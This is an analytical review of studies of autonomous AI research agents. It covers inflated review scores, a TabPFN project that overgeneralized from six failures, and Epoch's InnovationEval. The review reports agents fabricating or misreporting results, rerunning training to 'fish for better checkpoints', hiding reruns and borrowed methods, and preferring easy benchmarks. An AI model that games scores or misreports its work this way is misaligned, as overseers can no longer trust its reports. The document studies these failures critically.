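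*When Do Causal Discovery Algorithms Disagree?* (2026), another paper by Claude Code, is about algorithms that use data to infer which variables affect which others. These algorithms rely on assumptions that may be false. Claude Code found that its checks detected violations of assumptions about the data's distribution more reliably than violations of assumptions about causal structure, for which they were close to chance. Zhang and colleagues consider this a useful insight supported by weak evidence. They also complain that Claude Code sometimes highlights its own method where it was neither the best nor the second best.

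The study does not report how many underpowered papers overreached. The closest measure is a keyword count of complaints in the manuscript-only reviews, in which Zhang and colleagues found 79 mentions of overclaiming for Kimi Code, 44 for Claude Code and 27 for Codex. The count is crude, but it fits the two cases. Codex had more underpowered papers than Claude Code but drew fewer complaints about overclaiming.

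### Scores with and without the artifacts

Every agent's average score was lower in artifact-aware review. The last three columns split the artifact-aware average by reviewer:

| Papers by | Manuscript-only | Artifact-aware | Codex as reviewer | Claude Code as reviewer | Kimi Code as reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.59 | 2.9 | 4.6 | 6.2 |
| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
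| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 5.0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the inability to inspect code "causes" the manuscript-only reviewer to overrate these papers substantially. The scores alone can't establish this, because the artifact-aware reviewers were also different models using a different rubric, which allowed only even-numbered scores and called for automatic rejection if the numbers did not match the files. One of them, Kimi Code, scored all three sets of papers higher than the manuscript-only reviewer did, even though it saw the same files as the other two. A cleaner test would give the same reviewers the same rubric, with and without the files.

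There is still decent evidence that the files mattered. Codex's papers had the cleanest artifacts, and their average score fell by 0.42 points, about half as much as the other agents' scores. If the artifact-aware reviewers had just been harsher, the three drops should have been similar. The content of the reviews also supports this. The manuscript-only reviewer almost never questioned whether results were valid and mostly checked whether different parts of the paper agreed. As artifact-aware reviewers, Codex and Claude Code flagged many fabricated results, and the Cornell team confirmed most of the issues they raised. Kimi Code's checks were superficial and sometimes produced false alarms.

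Access to files helps reviewers much less in catching conclusions that are broader than the evidence. The compiler paper averaged 5.33 in artifact-aware review, and only one of the 117 papers did better. The more candid CLIP paper got 4.00. Reviewers without files can notice narrow evidence if they look for it. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a study of five papers written by another autonomous system, AI reviewers who read only the manuscripts gave the papers low ratings for generality.

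The manuscript-only scores are also a poor guide to which papers human reviewers accept. Zhang and colleagues ran the tool on 200 papers submitted to ICLR in 2025, half of them accepted. Human reviewers had given the accepted papers an average of 6.54 and the rejected ones 5.02, a gap of 1.52 points. The tool gave them 5.59 and 5.34, a gap of 0.25. If the scores are roughly normal, a random accepted paper scores higher than a random rejected one about 60% of the time with the tool and 91% with the human reviewers. The comparison favors the human reviewers because the conference bases its decisions partly on their scores. But 60% is not much better than the 50% expected by chance, so although Claude Code's average of 5.45 falls between the tool's averages for rejected and accepted human papers, it is very weak evidence of whether Claude Code's papers would be accepted.

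The tool's written comments were more informative. Zhang and colleagues read each review and labelled its recommendation as accept or reject, counting borderline and conditional acceptances as accept. By this measure, the tool recommended accepting 76% of the human papers that had been accepted and 52% of those that had been rejected, compared with 41% of Claude Code's papers, 13% of Codex's and 5% of Kimi Code's. Jiang and Ng explain in *Tech Overview* that they built the tool to give researchers quick feedback. It was not designed to decide which papers to accept.

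### Credit for candid negative results

Both kinds of automated reviewer treated frank reporting of negative results as a strength. Zhang and colleagues write that human reviewers would not, but this is their own judgement, as they did not have conference reviewers read the agents' papers. They also told the artifact-aware reviewers in their guidelines that negative results with honest analysis can be significant, so those reviewers were partly following instructions.

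The published scores give mixed support. Claude Code wrote three papers with a negative result in the title, and their manuscript-only scores averaged 5.97, compared with 5.45 for all its papers. Codex wrote five such papers, which averaged 4.94, almost the same as its overall 4.93. In a more striking case, a Codex pilot on outdated programming answers had only 12 test items but tied for the highest manuscript-only score of all 117 papers, 6.3.

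A 12-item pilot probably shouldn't get into a top conference, however honest it is, but it seems right to give it some credit for candour. If reviewers penalize an agent for writing "pilot" but not for writing "benchmark-composition-independent", an agent that revises its papers to please them will learn to drop the first phrase and keep the second. It would be better for reviewers to score separately whether the claim fits the evidence and whether the evidence is enough to publish.

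### A test with more compute

To test whether agents run thin experiments because they lack computing power, Zhang and colleagues had Codex repeat the eight GPU topics on H100 cards, which are faster and have more memory, again with three papers per topic. The average artifact-aware score fell from 4.50 to 4.26, which Zhang and colleagues describe as not a significant difference. The changes by topic ranged from a gain of 0.22 points to a loss of 1.00. The upper end of a rough 95% interval calculated from those eight changes is an average gain of about 0.2 points.

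So better hardware did little or nothing for Codex's scores. Zhang and colleagues say this confirms that the limiting factor is the agent's ability to design experiments. That may well be true, but they tested only one agent, the one that planned the fewest experiments. Codex may have left much of the extra capacity unused. The comparison can't show whether it did, because it reports only review scores and not how many seeds, datasets and models the new papers used. An agent told explicitly to spend the extra hours on more datasets might have done better.

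## A few failed attempts reported as a general negative result: the TabPFN project

The ResearchArena agents' overreaching claims were mostly about things that had worked, but an agent can also claim too much about things that failed. In mid-2026, an agent tested a handful of candidate warning signals inside a machine-learning model, found that none worked, and wrote a paper concluding that no signal of that kind would help. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the run as one of two case studies.

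### How a shadow evaluation works

In a shadow evaluation, an agent gets the central question of a research paper that is not yet public. It writes its own paper, and the original authors grade that paper as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer or remember it from training, and the graders have spent months on the same problem.

Kirgis and colleagues developed the method because they were dissatisfied with the alternatives. Benchmarks with automatic scoring leave out open-ended questions. Blind peer review is noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and mention only the ones that are accepted.

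They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. Each agent ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with extra-high reasoning effort in OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent framework. Each agent had a virtual machine, web access, $3,000 of credit for calls to the model, separate credit for GPUs, and a five-day deadline. Humans stepped in to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable rewrite.

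The original authors rejected both papers. The paper on controlling the personality of language models received 2 out of 6, and the TabPFN paper received 1, the lowest possible score. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who graded the TabPFN paper, gave it 1 out of 4 for quality and 2 out of 4 each for clarity, significance and originality, and reported being completely certain of the assessment.

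### The problem the agent had to solve

TabPFN makes predictions from tables, such as hospital records with one row per patient. It is a prior-fitted network (PFN), meaning its developers trained it in advance on millions of artificial datasets. A user gives it some labelled rows and some unlabelled rows, and it predicts the missing labels in one pass, with no further training.

The predictions can get worse when the new rows come from a different population, such as another hospital's patients, and the user gets no warning. The agent's job was to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy on a batch of new data was materially worse. The alarm could use the model, a labelled batch of familiar data and the new batch without its labels.

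Checking whether the data have changed is not enough, because many changes, such as rescaling a column, are harmless, and people soon ignore an alarm that goes off for them. The agent could inspect the model's internal activations and gradients (which show how small changes to the model would affect its errors). Nguyen's team also asked for a method that used something specific to PFNs and would work worse, or not at all, with an ordinary model.

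### The run

The agent considered six approaches and dropped all of them within fourteen hours. The signals it tested included the model's attention to the labelled rows and a kind of gradient. It then committed to writing a paper that reported a negative result, about 40 hours earlier than it had planned. More than 100 hours remained before the original deadline, but it never changed its basic approach again.

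The agent spent most of the remaining work making the negative result more thorough. It found and fixed a missing directory that kept crashing four rented GPU machines. It sent a first draft to AI reviewers and revised it through ten rounds of review, each of which ended in a "weak reject". A replication on a second tabular model briefly seemed to reverse the finding, until the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

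The agent declared the work finished with three and a half hours left. After the extension, it submitted a final draft two hours before the new deadline. Its own reviewer still recommended a weak reject, and 59% of the $3,000 budget was unspent.

According to Nguyen's summary, the finished paper had two negative findings. The first was that no alarm can detect concept shift, where the relation between inputs and labels changes but the inputs do not. The second was that for covariate shift, where the inputs change, signals from inside the model did not beat methods that don't use its internals. The agent also proposed its own alarm, which used only the model's predictions, and reported that the alarm beat two existing methods, Detectron and D3M, on artificial shifts.

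### "Proof by example"

Nguyen objected mainly to the second finding. After a few signals failed, the agent concluded that "there are no signals we can use", which Nguyen called "a huge leap" and a "proof by example" fallacy. Nguyen did not dispute the experiments, and agreed from experience that the signals the agent tried don't work.

A single working signal would prove that one exists, but a few failures say little about the signals that nobody has tried. Suppose the agent had drawn its six signals at random from all those worth trying, that a share *p* of these work, and that its experiments never miss a working one. The chance of six failures in a row is then

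(1 − p)⁶

The chance of six failures in a row stays above 5% until *p*, the share of candidate signals that work, reaches about 39%. Six failures are therefore compatible with more than a third of all candidate signals working. If the experiments were small enough to miss a working signal half the time, that limit rises to about 79%. Even with perfect experiments, it would take 59 failures in a row to bring the limit below 5%, and that would still only show that few signals work, not that none do.

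The real evidence was probably weaker than this. The same agent thought of all six approaches within a few hours, so it may well have overlooked the same thing in all of them. It also used mostly artificial shifts, made by altering real tables, and used real shifts only in its last set of experiments. The alarm based on predictions had an AUROC of 0.76 on artificial shifts and 0.60 on real ones. (AUROC is the chance that the alarm ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, and guessing gives 0.5.) Since this positive result shrank so much on real shifts, a negative result from artificial shifts may not carry over either.

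### What a general negative claim needs

Sometimes a proof is available. The agent's claim about concept shift is an example. Suppose a hospital changes how it codes a diagnosis while its patients stay the same. The alarm has access to the model, the old labelled batch and the new unlabelled rows, and none of these is statistically any different from what it would be without the change. For any alarm whatsoever, then,

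P(alarm | concept shift) = P(alarm | no shift)

An alarm that goes off 5% of the time when nothing has changed will catch 5% of such shifts. This is true of any alarm, including those not yet invented, and no experiments are needed to show it.

The argument does not extend to covariate shift, because there the inputs do change and could leave a trace inside the model. Without a proof, the agent could have defined a family of signals, such as everything computable from the model's attention, and trained a detector on examples of harmful and harmless shifts. A well-trained detector's failure to tell them apart would be much better evidence about the whole family than the failure of six hand-designed statistics. The agent could also have planted a known signal and checked that the experiments found it, since a null result might otherwise only mean that the tests were too weak.

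The easiest fix would have been to say only that these six statistics did not beat simpler methods in these tests. That is a good finding, though probably not enough for a NeurIPS paper.

### A signal the agent missed

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, November 2026) presents a detector that does use the model's internals. Its four authors and research question match those of the original project, so it is evidently the paper the agent was shadowing.

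The detector, CALD, briefly retrains the decoder, the last part of the network, which turns internal features into predictions. It does so with two goals at once:

L(θ) = L_anchor(θ) + L_disagree(θ)

Here θ stands for the decoder's weights. The first term is low when the model correctly labels a set of familiar rows, the anchor. The second is low when the model's predictions for the new batch differ from its original ones. If the new rows resemble the familiar ones, it is hard to change the new rows' predictions without making those for the anchor worse, so L_anchor stays high. If the new rows are very different, their predictions can change with little effect on the anchor, and L_anchor ends up lower. CALD first repeats the procedure on 50 batches of familiar data, then raises an alarm if L_anchor for the new batch falls within the lowest 5% of those values.

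The agent's instructions had contained the main ingredients. They listed gradients with respect to the decoder among the things a PFN provides, and named Detectron and D3M, two earlier methods based on disagreement.

Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD on TabPFN and a similar model, TabICL, with seven harmful shifts and seven that reduced accuracy little or not at all. Averaging their results gives:

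| Detector | Alarms on harmful shifts | Silence on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD on TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD on TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| Model's confidence in its top answer | 95% | 45% |

CALD is a counterexample to the claim that no internal signal can be used, but it is much weaker evidence against the milder claim that internal signals don't beat simpler methods. The model's confidence in its top answer, which can be measured without access to its internals, caught harmful shifts about as well as the better version of CALD. CALD's advantage was fewer false alarms, mainly on TabICL. The comparison also somewhat favored CALD, because its developers chose a learning rate for each dataset partly by looking at shifted data, though they report similar average detection with a fixed rate.

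The agent's milder conclusion may therefore be close to the truth for TabPFN itself, but six failures were not enough evidence for it.

Nguyen and colleagues also make a general negative claim, that no monitor of this type can respond perfectly to harm alone, but they support it with a lemma instead of a list of failures. Roughly, accuracy falls only when more of the data lands where the model makes mistakes, while the monitor's signal reacts to changes anywhere in the data.

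### Honest files and a bad inference

Kirgis and colleagues read the raw calls to the language model and all the code that the agents had saved. The log analysis took the team over a hundred hours, according to Kapoor and Narayanan's essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026). They found no significant reward hacking, which they define as hiding or misrepresenting experiments or data to support a more compelling conclusion. The agents provided a single script to reproduce all their results. Subagents, helpers that the main agent starts for particular tasks, made up or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case before the final draft.

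The agents started with more marketable claims and gave them up when the experiments failed. This was better conduct than the team had expected. Before the runs, seven of eleven collaborators predicted they would find cherry-picked results or statistical fishing in at least one project.

Some collaborators argued that settling on a negative result so early was similar to reward hacking. Kirgis and colleagues disagree, because their definition requires the agent to trick a reviewer into giving a high score to an attractive but unsupported result. Checking the tables against the logs would have found nothing wrong, because the records were sound. The agent's mistake was to conclude that no signal works because the ones it tried had failed.

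Readers didn't need the files to catch the overreach either, because they could compare the number of signals tested with the word "no". Nguyen apparently worked from the manuscript, since Nguyen guessed at one point that some of its engineering details came from the agent's code repository.

The study's design may have encouraged the agent to overgeneralize, because it had to submit a paper and had no option to report failure. After six failed attempts, it could either try a seventh idea or present the failures as a finding. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge the design's possible influence, but they think a human researcher might have gone back to exploring while there was still time.

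### AI reviewers that found the flaw

The agent's own reviewer was a subagent that saw only the finished PDF and a NeurIPS review form. In its final review, the subagent raised Nguyen's objection in more measured language, writing that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage". Like Nguyen, it also noticed that the paper contributed little new and compared its alarm with home-made versions of existing methods even though the original code was public.

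The two reviews differed in how much weight they gave the flaw. Nguyen wrote that it "immediately invalidates" one of the paper's major contributions. The subagent listed it alongside numerous minor concerns and recommended a weak reject, and the agent treated all the items as similarly important. An agent can work through most of such a list without addressing the fatal flaw. A more useful review form might ask which objection would invalidate the main claim and what experiment would answer it.

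The agents could also consult three outside AI reviewers. Two were critical, but the third, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports as important context. They gave it too much weight, since this is the same lenient tool that Zhang and colleagues used in the ResearchArena study.

### Caveats instead of a new idea

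Both agents responded to serious criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They also ran further checks, but on the same approach. The TabPFN agent stopped looking about 40 hours earlier than planned, and it could have used that time to start a subagent that hadn't been told about the failed attempts.

Narrowing a claim is often the right response to criticism, but the agent did not narrow its main claim here. Nguyen praised the agent for documenting its limitations, "sometimes overstating" them, yet the introduction Nguyen read still listed the general negative result as a contribution. Readers of such a paper see the broad conclusion several pages before the reasons not to believe it.

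Caveats also can't make a narrow result interesting. If the agent had qualified its claim until it covered only the six statistics, the paper would have been correct, but it would still have left the original question unanswered. Only another approach could have changed that, and the agent had about $1,770 left to try one. (A later section looks at agents that find a flaw and leave the claim as it was.)

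The agents' reviewers never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of self-review. This is weak evidence of good judgement because, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. The specific overlap with Nguyen's comments is somewhat better evidence that the subagent understood the problem, though a reviewer that raises enough objections will sometimes include the right one.

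### A second model, and how far to trust the grade

To check whether OpenClaw or Opus 4.8 caused the problems, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model and Codex agent software, allowing the same time and budget. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, and had little left for testing its chosen solution at scale. It did find a dataset with a real shift and registered its hypotheses before testing them, but it too ended with underpowered experiments and a negative finding. Kirgis and colleagues don't report how broadly it worded that finding, so the rerun is better evidence that underpowered experiments recur than that overreaching conclusions do.

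Cong Lu, a co-creator of The AI Scientist, says in Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Nature* news story, that the agents had too few guardrails and that a more constraining framework could easily fix some of the problems. The Codex run doesn't settle this, since its setup was lighter than the one Lu has in mind.

Nguyen knew while grading the paper that an AI had written it, was a co-author of the evaluation, and already had a positive answer to a question that the agent had declared hopeless. The agent also claimed to beat D3M, which Nguyen had helped to develop, though Nguyen called that comparison "the only respectable result" in the paper. These conflicts are a reason to treat the score of 1 with caution. They matter less for the "proof by example" objection, because anyone can check it and the agent's own reviewer, which had no rival method to defend, also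 raised it.

Two projects are also far too few to estimate how often agents make this mistake. Kapoor and Narayanan add that they are known for doubting that AI will soon automate its own research, and that this view could have affected the study's design and their reading of the logs. The team planned follow-up runs on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5. By mid-August, it was testing better models and collecting papers for these runs.

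## Lucky reruns reported as progress: Epoch AI's InnovationEval

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, built InnovationEval to test whether agents can invent machine-learning methods as good as those of human researchers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarizes the early results. When none of its ideas worked, the TabPFN agent wrote a paper about the failure. Two other agents had almost as little to show for their work, but they repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the luckiest scores as an improvement.

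### A method to match

A language model first learns to predict text, and post-training then teaches it to follow instructions or solve problems. Epoch asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and worked alone from the first idea to the decision to stop.

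Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a human-invented method that neither model had seen. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) introduced SDPO. In this method, a model attempts a problem, receives feedback such as an error message or a correct solution from another of its attempts, and rereads its answer alongside the feedback. Training then moves its predictions at each word towards those it makes when it can see the feedback, so it learns where it went wrong and not only that it failed.

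The older method in the comparison was an improved version of GRPO, which gives every word of an attempt the same credit or blame. On 131 programming problems, this version raised a small model's accuracy from 27.9% to 41.2%, and SDPO raised it to 48.8%.

Sol made a small gain on Epoch's main metrics and Fable 5 made none. Both wrote as if they had succeeded.

### Fishing for better checkpoints

The same training program scores slightly differently each time it runs, which is why a single seed was weak evidence in the ResearchArena papers. When Sol and Fable 5 got stuck, they exploited this variation by running nearly the same training again and keeping the best scores, which were real measurements. According to Owen and Bye, the transcripts show that both agents recognised that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

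Fable 5 mentioned the reruns in its write-up, but only in passing and only for some of its metrics. A careful reader could still have asked how many runs there had been and how the others had scored. Sol's write-up didn't mention the reruns, so its readers had no reason to ask.

A reviewer who can see the result files has a better chance of catching a lucky rerun. Runs with almost the same configuration are easy to spot there if the agent kept them all, and a simple program could flag any reported score that is the highest in such a group. The reviewer would still need the transcript to learn why the agent launched those runs, since repeating an experiment is normally good practice.

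### What the best of ten runs is worth

Suppose a new method does nothing, so that its scores vary around the baseline's true average μ, with a standard deviation of σ. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the runs are independent, the best of *n* runs stays below a given value only if every run does:

P(best of n ≤ μ + zσ) = Φ(z)ⁿ

Here Φ(z) is the chance that a single run scores at most *z* standard deviations above the average. The expected best score follows from this formula. The last two columns convert it into points for two levels of noise, the 0.8 points assumed for the invented image classifier and 1.3 points:

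| Runs | Expected best, in standard deviations above the average | Apparent gain if σ = 0.8 | Apparent gain if σ = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.5 | 2.4 |

In the classifier example, the baseline scored 80.1%. If that is its true average, an agent that runs the classifier ten times with a useless term can expect a best score of about 81.3%, slightly more than the 81.2% in the example. An agent that compares the best of ten runs with a single baseline run will see a lead of at least 1.1 points more than half the time, compared with one time in six if it runs each version once.

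Five reruns already produce three quarters of the gain from ten. The best of ten also varies less than a single run, with a standard deviation of about 0.59σ, so an agent that repeated the whole exercise would probably find a similar gain and might take it as confirmation of the first.

The 1.3 in the last column is realistic. When Hübotter and colleagues trained a model on programming problems with several versions of SDPO, the standard deviation across three seeds was between 1.1 and 1.4 points. Reporting the best of ten reruns of a useless method would therefore add about 2.0 points, roughly a quarter of the 7.6 points by which SDPO beat GRPO. Owen and Bye's summary gives neither the number of reruns nor the noise in Epoch's metrics, so it can't be used to estimate how much Sol or Fable 5 gained from reruns. But an agent could plausibly appear to achieve a modest fraction of SDPO's improvement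 through reruns alone.

No realistic number of reruns could produce the whole 7.6 points by luck, because that is almost six standard deviations. Luck is a serious explanation mainly when the claimed gain is small, and a stuck agent will usually have only small gains to report.

### A better model or a better method

Epoch had asked for a better technique, and a good checkpoint from a lucky run is weak evidence of one, because ten runs of the baseline would also have produced a good checkpoint. Some training runs do produce better models than others, so anyone who just wants a good model should keep the best one, after checking it on new questions.

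Picking the highest-scoring attempt can also be a sensible way to search. *Fork-and-Flush* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) splits an agent's work into parallel branches, lets each run for a while with a fresh chat history, and continues from the branch with the highest score. Over 13 long research and engineering tasks, this scored 44.4% better than taking the best of several separate runs with the same total computing power. Choosing between branches can be informative because they can contain different ideas, whereas choosing between near-identical reruns of the same idea mostly selects noise.

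Even a sensible search leaves the winner with a flattering score, because good luck helped it to win. The remedies are cheap and familiar:

- Report every run. Readers can then take the average, or at least see that 81.3% was the best of ten.
- Fix the number of runs in advance. Otherwise the agent can stop whenever it gets lucky, and "we ran it four times" sounds more innocent than it is.
- Retest the winner on fresh seeds and report only the new scores. Five fresh runs of the useless term would average about 80.1%, give or take 0.4, and the gain would be gone.

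The retest has to be final. An agent that repeats it until the result looks good is back where it started.

Giving the baseline ten tries as well would remove the bias, but comparing only the best scores wastes information. With σ at 0.8, the difference between two best-of-ten scores has a standard deviation of about 0.66 points, compared with 0.36 for the difference between two averages of ten.

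Hübotter and colleagues also report best scores in one of their main comparisons. They give the highest accuracy each method reached within one hour and within five hours, using the settings that did best at five hours. This probably raises all the scores a little. But they explain it beside the results and score GRPO the same way, so most of the bias should cancel out in the comparison.

Sol and Fable 5 almost certainly had enough compute for a fair test. A run in those experiments took four GPUs about six hours, or 24 GPU-hours, so the 3,000 GPU-hour budget was enough for about 125 runs. Running five seeds each for the new method and the baseline would take ten runs, or 8% of the budget.

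### From 35% of the human gain to 15%

By a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and when Owen and Bye compared scores at similar wall-clock times, the figure fell to 15%. The slower training may not account for the whole drop, because the 15% also counts only the improvement they considered in scope, which excluded gains from reruns.

A method can slow training down by doing more work in each step, for instance by generating more attempts at each problem. If the agent compares it with the baseline after the same number of steps, the new method has run for longer. The baseline could have trained for more steps in that time.

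That time can make a large difference to scores. On chemistry questions in the SDPO experiments, GRPO's best score was 65.9% within one hour and 74.5% within five. This 8.6-point gain is larger than SDPO's 6.4-point lead over GRPO at five hours. A comparison that gave one method five hours and the other only one could make either look better.

Even when methods are compared at equal training time, their ranking can depend on the time limit. On biology questions, SDPO led the same model trained with GRPO by 50.6% to 35.1% after one hour but trailed by 56.8% to 59.9% after five. An agent should report scores at several times, or the whole learning curve. A reviewer can correct for training time from the logs if they include timestamps, and from the manuscript alone if the agent plots accuracy against hours. A plot of accuracy against training steps alone doesn't show the slowdown.

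### Mechanisms that did little

Both agents described their new mechanisms in detail, though the mechanisms did little. They barely acknowledged existing work, including work that their reasoning showed they had built on. Sol's small improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods it had access to.

Owen and Bye say that the agents left out that their methods were "unhelpful, pre-existing, or both", but they don't accuse either write-up of outright falsehood. A fact-checker who checked each sentence separately might approve them all. The write-ups are still misleading, because a reader will reasonably assume that a mechanism that gets a page of explanation contributed to the score, and that a method presented without a source is new.

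An ablation on several seeds would test the first assumption, and the agent could report the result next to its description of the mechanism. A reviewer with only the manuscript can ask for the ablation if it is missing, but usually can't work out what its result would be.

For the second, a reviewer who knows the field may recognise the borrowed method from the manuscript. The trajectory is better evidence, because it can show the agent discussing the earlier work before writing the code. It is especially useful for checking a claim of novelty, which depends on where the method came from.

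### Cheating, confusion or incoherence

Owen and Bye write that the reruns were likely reward hacking, meaning that the agents pursued a high score in a way that defeated the purpose of the score. But they say it is unclear how far this reflects intentional cheating, genuine confusion or incoherent behaviour.

Confusion seems the least likely of these explanations for the reruns. An agent that thought it was collecting more evidence would not normally describe the runs as fishing. Fable 5 might still have misunderstood the rules and thought that any high-scoring checkpoint was a legitimate answer. That would explain why it wrote down its purpose so plainly and mentioned some of the reruns in the write-up, which an agent trying to deceive would have had reason to avoid.

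Incoherence is harder to rule out. Over a long project, an agent can recognise a problem and later fail to take it into account when writing the paper. But if incoherence were the only cause, some of the omissions should have made the work look worse, and the ones that Owen and Bye report (reruns, earlier work, the weakness of the mechanisms) all made it look better. This is weak evidence against incoherence alone, because there were only two write-ups and an omission that made the work look worse would have been less worth reporting.

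The setting may matter as well as the model. When Kirgis and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the TabPFN project, it registered its hypotheses before testing them, which is close to the opposite of fishing. That project ended with a human reading a paper, whereas InnovationEval gave the agent a baseline score to beat. The target score may explain the difference, but the two tasks also differed in many other ways, so this is only a guess. Giving the same agent the same problem with and without a target score would be an easy way to test it.

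Epoch corrected the results by excluding the gains from reruns, which didn't require settling the question of intent. Intent matters more for prevention. A confused agent might only need a clear rule about reruns, but one that already knows they inflate its score might ignore the rule or stop writing down its reasons. Requiring a complete list of runs from the system that launches them, rather than from the agent, would work in both cases.

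### Models that already knew the method

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out while Epoch was finishing the study. Their training data was more recent and probably included the SDPO paper, and both models showed signs of having memorised its details. Epoch therefore couldn't test whether they would have invented the method, but it did test whether they could make it work.

Astra got the highest score of any model by building on a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It didn't mention SDPO in its write-up or say that it had started from existing work, although it had searched the provided code for "SDPO". The score may accurately measure the program's performance, but a reader would take the write-up as evidence that Astra can invent such methods, whereas Owen and Bye think the score came mostly from memory.

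Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. It then presented a different change as its main novelty, though that change contributed little to its score. Epoch also gave the older Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper. None of these attempts matched the original result. Owen and Bye take this as a sign that both having ideas and carrying them out remain bottlenecks.

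The SDPO paper offers a possible reason why an agent might abandon the right idea. SDPO uses the model as its own teacher, and Hübotter and colleagues found that training eventually broke down if the teacher changed as fast as the student. That version reached only 36.1% on the programming problems, while versions with a frozen or slowly changing teacher reached between 48.8% and 50.6%. GRPO, the baseline, scored 41.2%, so someone who implemented the central idea without this safeguard would have seen it lose. SDPO also did worse than GRPO on one of the smallest models they tried, so a pilot on a small model could have been misleading too. Owen and Bye don't say what went wrong in Fable 5.1's experiments, but a few negative results were weak grounds for dropping the method, much as six failed signals were for the TabPFN agent.

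### One innovation

InnovationEval has so far covered only one innovation. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is "far from automating AI R&D". One clear failure is enough to show that these agents can't yet do every part of such research alone, but not how far they are from doing so. Owen and Bye call the results early and plan to repeat the method on more cases. They also note that progress has been exceptionally fast. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by November, Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

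The human standard, SDPO, is also a success selected from many attempts, since most post-training ideas that researchers try never lead to a paper with a seven-point gain. Falling short of SDPO therefore doesn't show that Sol did worse than a typical researcher would have done with the same 3,000 GPU-hours.

One task is also weak evidence about which agent is better. Papailiopoulos found that separate runs of the same agent on the same task often level off at substantially different scores, and that the gaps persist even with considerably more computing power. If both agents had tried again, Fable 5 might have found a useful idea and Sol might have found nothing.

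In an October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe a separate Epoch study that tested six models on 11 tasks from Epoch's own work. Fable 5.1 and Astra roughly tied for the lead. Closed models from the leading companies did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, while models with downloadable weights struggled even with those. The models fell short when they had to design informative experiments and interpret the results.

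Agents have done much better at post-training when the goal was to fix a known fault. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in a language model, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. These agents also worked by raising benchmark scores, so luck could have inflated their results too. But Chen and colleagues tested the strongest methods again on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and the improvements carried over.

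## Choosing favourable benchmarks and runs: controlled tests of two AI scientist systems

Epoch AI found two agents reporting their luckiest runs, but transcripts alone aren't enough to tell what would have changed an agent's choice. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested this experimentally by giving two research agents the same task many times, changing one detail, and counting how often the agents chose differently.

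The agents were Agent Laboratory, from AMD and Johns Hopkins University, and The AI Scientist v2, from Sakana AI. The rates below are for 2025 software, which is old by this field's standards.

### A made-up puzzle

Luo and colleagues invented a puzzle because a model might have memorised the answers to well-known datasets in training, or an agent might pick such a dataset because it is popular and not because it is easy. Each item in the puzzle is a row of coloured shapes, labelled by whether it satisfies a hidden rule. A rule combines several conditions, for instance that the row has exactly three triangles and its fourth shape is red. The agent gets labelled rows and has to design a program that learns the rule.

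Because Luo and colleagues wrote the rules and the labels, they knew how hard each dataset was and what score a program could legitimately reach.

### Which benchmarks the agents picked

For the first test, they made 20 datasets, each harder than the last in one respect: a more complex rule, more kinds of symbol, or longer rows. Everything else, such as the number of examples, stayed the same. They gave the datasets random five-letter names and shuffled the list for every run. They also told the agent the best previous score on each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones. The agent had to choose four datasets, and a clear preference for easy ones counted as a failure. In a control condition, the agent saw no previous scores.

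The AI Scientist v2 failed. Its choices were spread fairly evenly when it saw no scores, but nearly half were from the easiest group when it did:

| Difficulty | With previous scores | Without previous scores |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 47.1% | 18.0% |
| Moderate | 16.4% | 17.9% |
| Standard | 11.5% | 22.6% |
| Hard | 9.0% | 18.2% |
| Extreme | 15.9% | 23.3% |

The scores almost certainly caused the shift, because nothing else differed between the conditions. It is less clear why the agent favoured datasets with high previous scores, since these leave little room for improvement and an agent trying to beat the record should avoid them. It may have taken high scores as a sign of a well-established benchmark. The figures cover only about a third of the 1,000 plans in each condition, because the rest didn't name any benchmarks.

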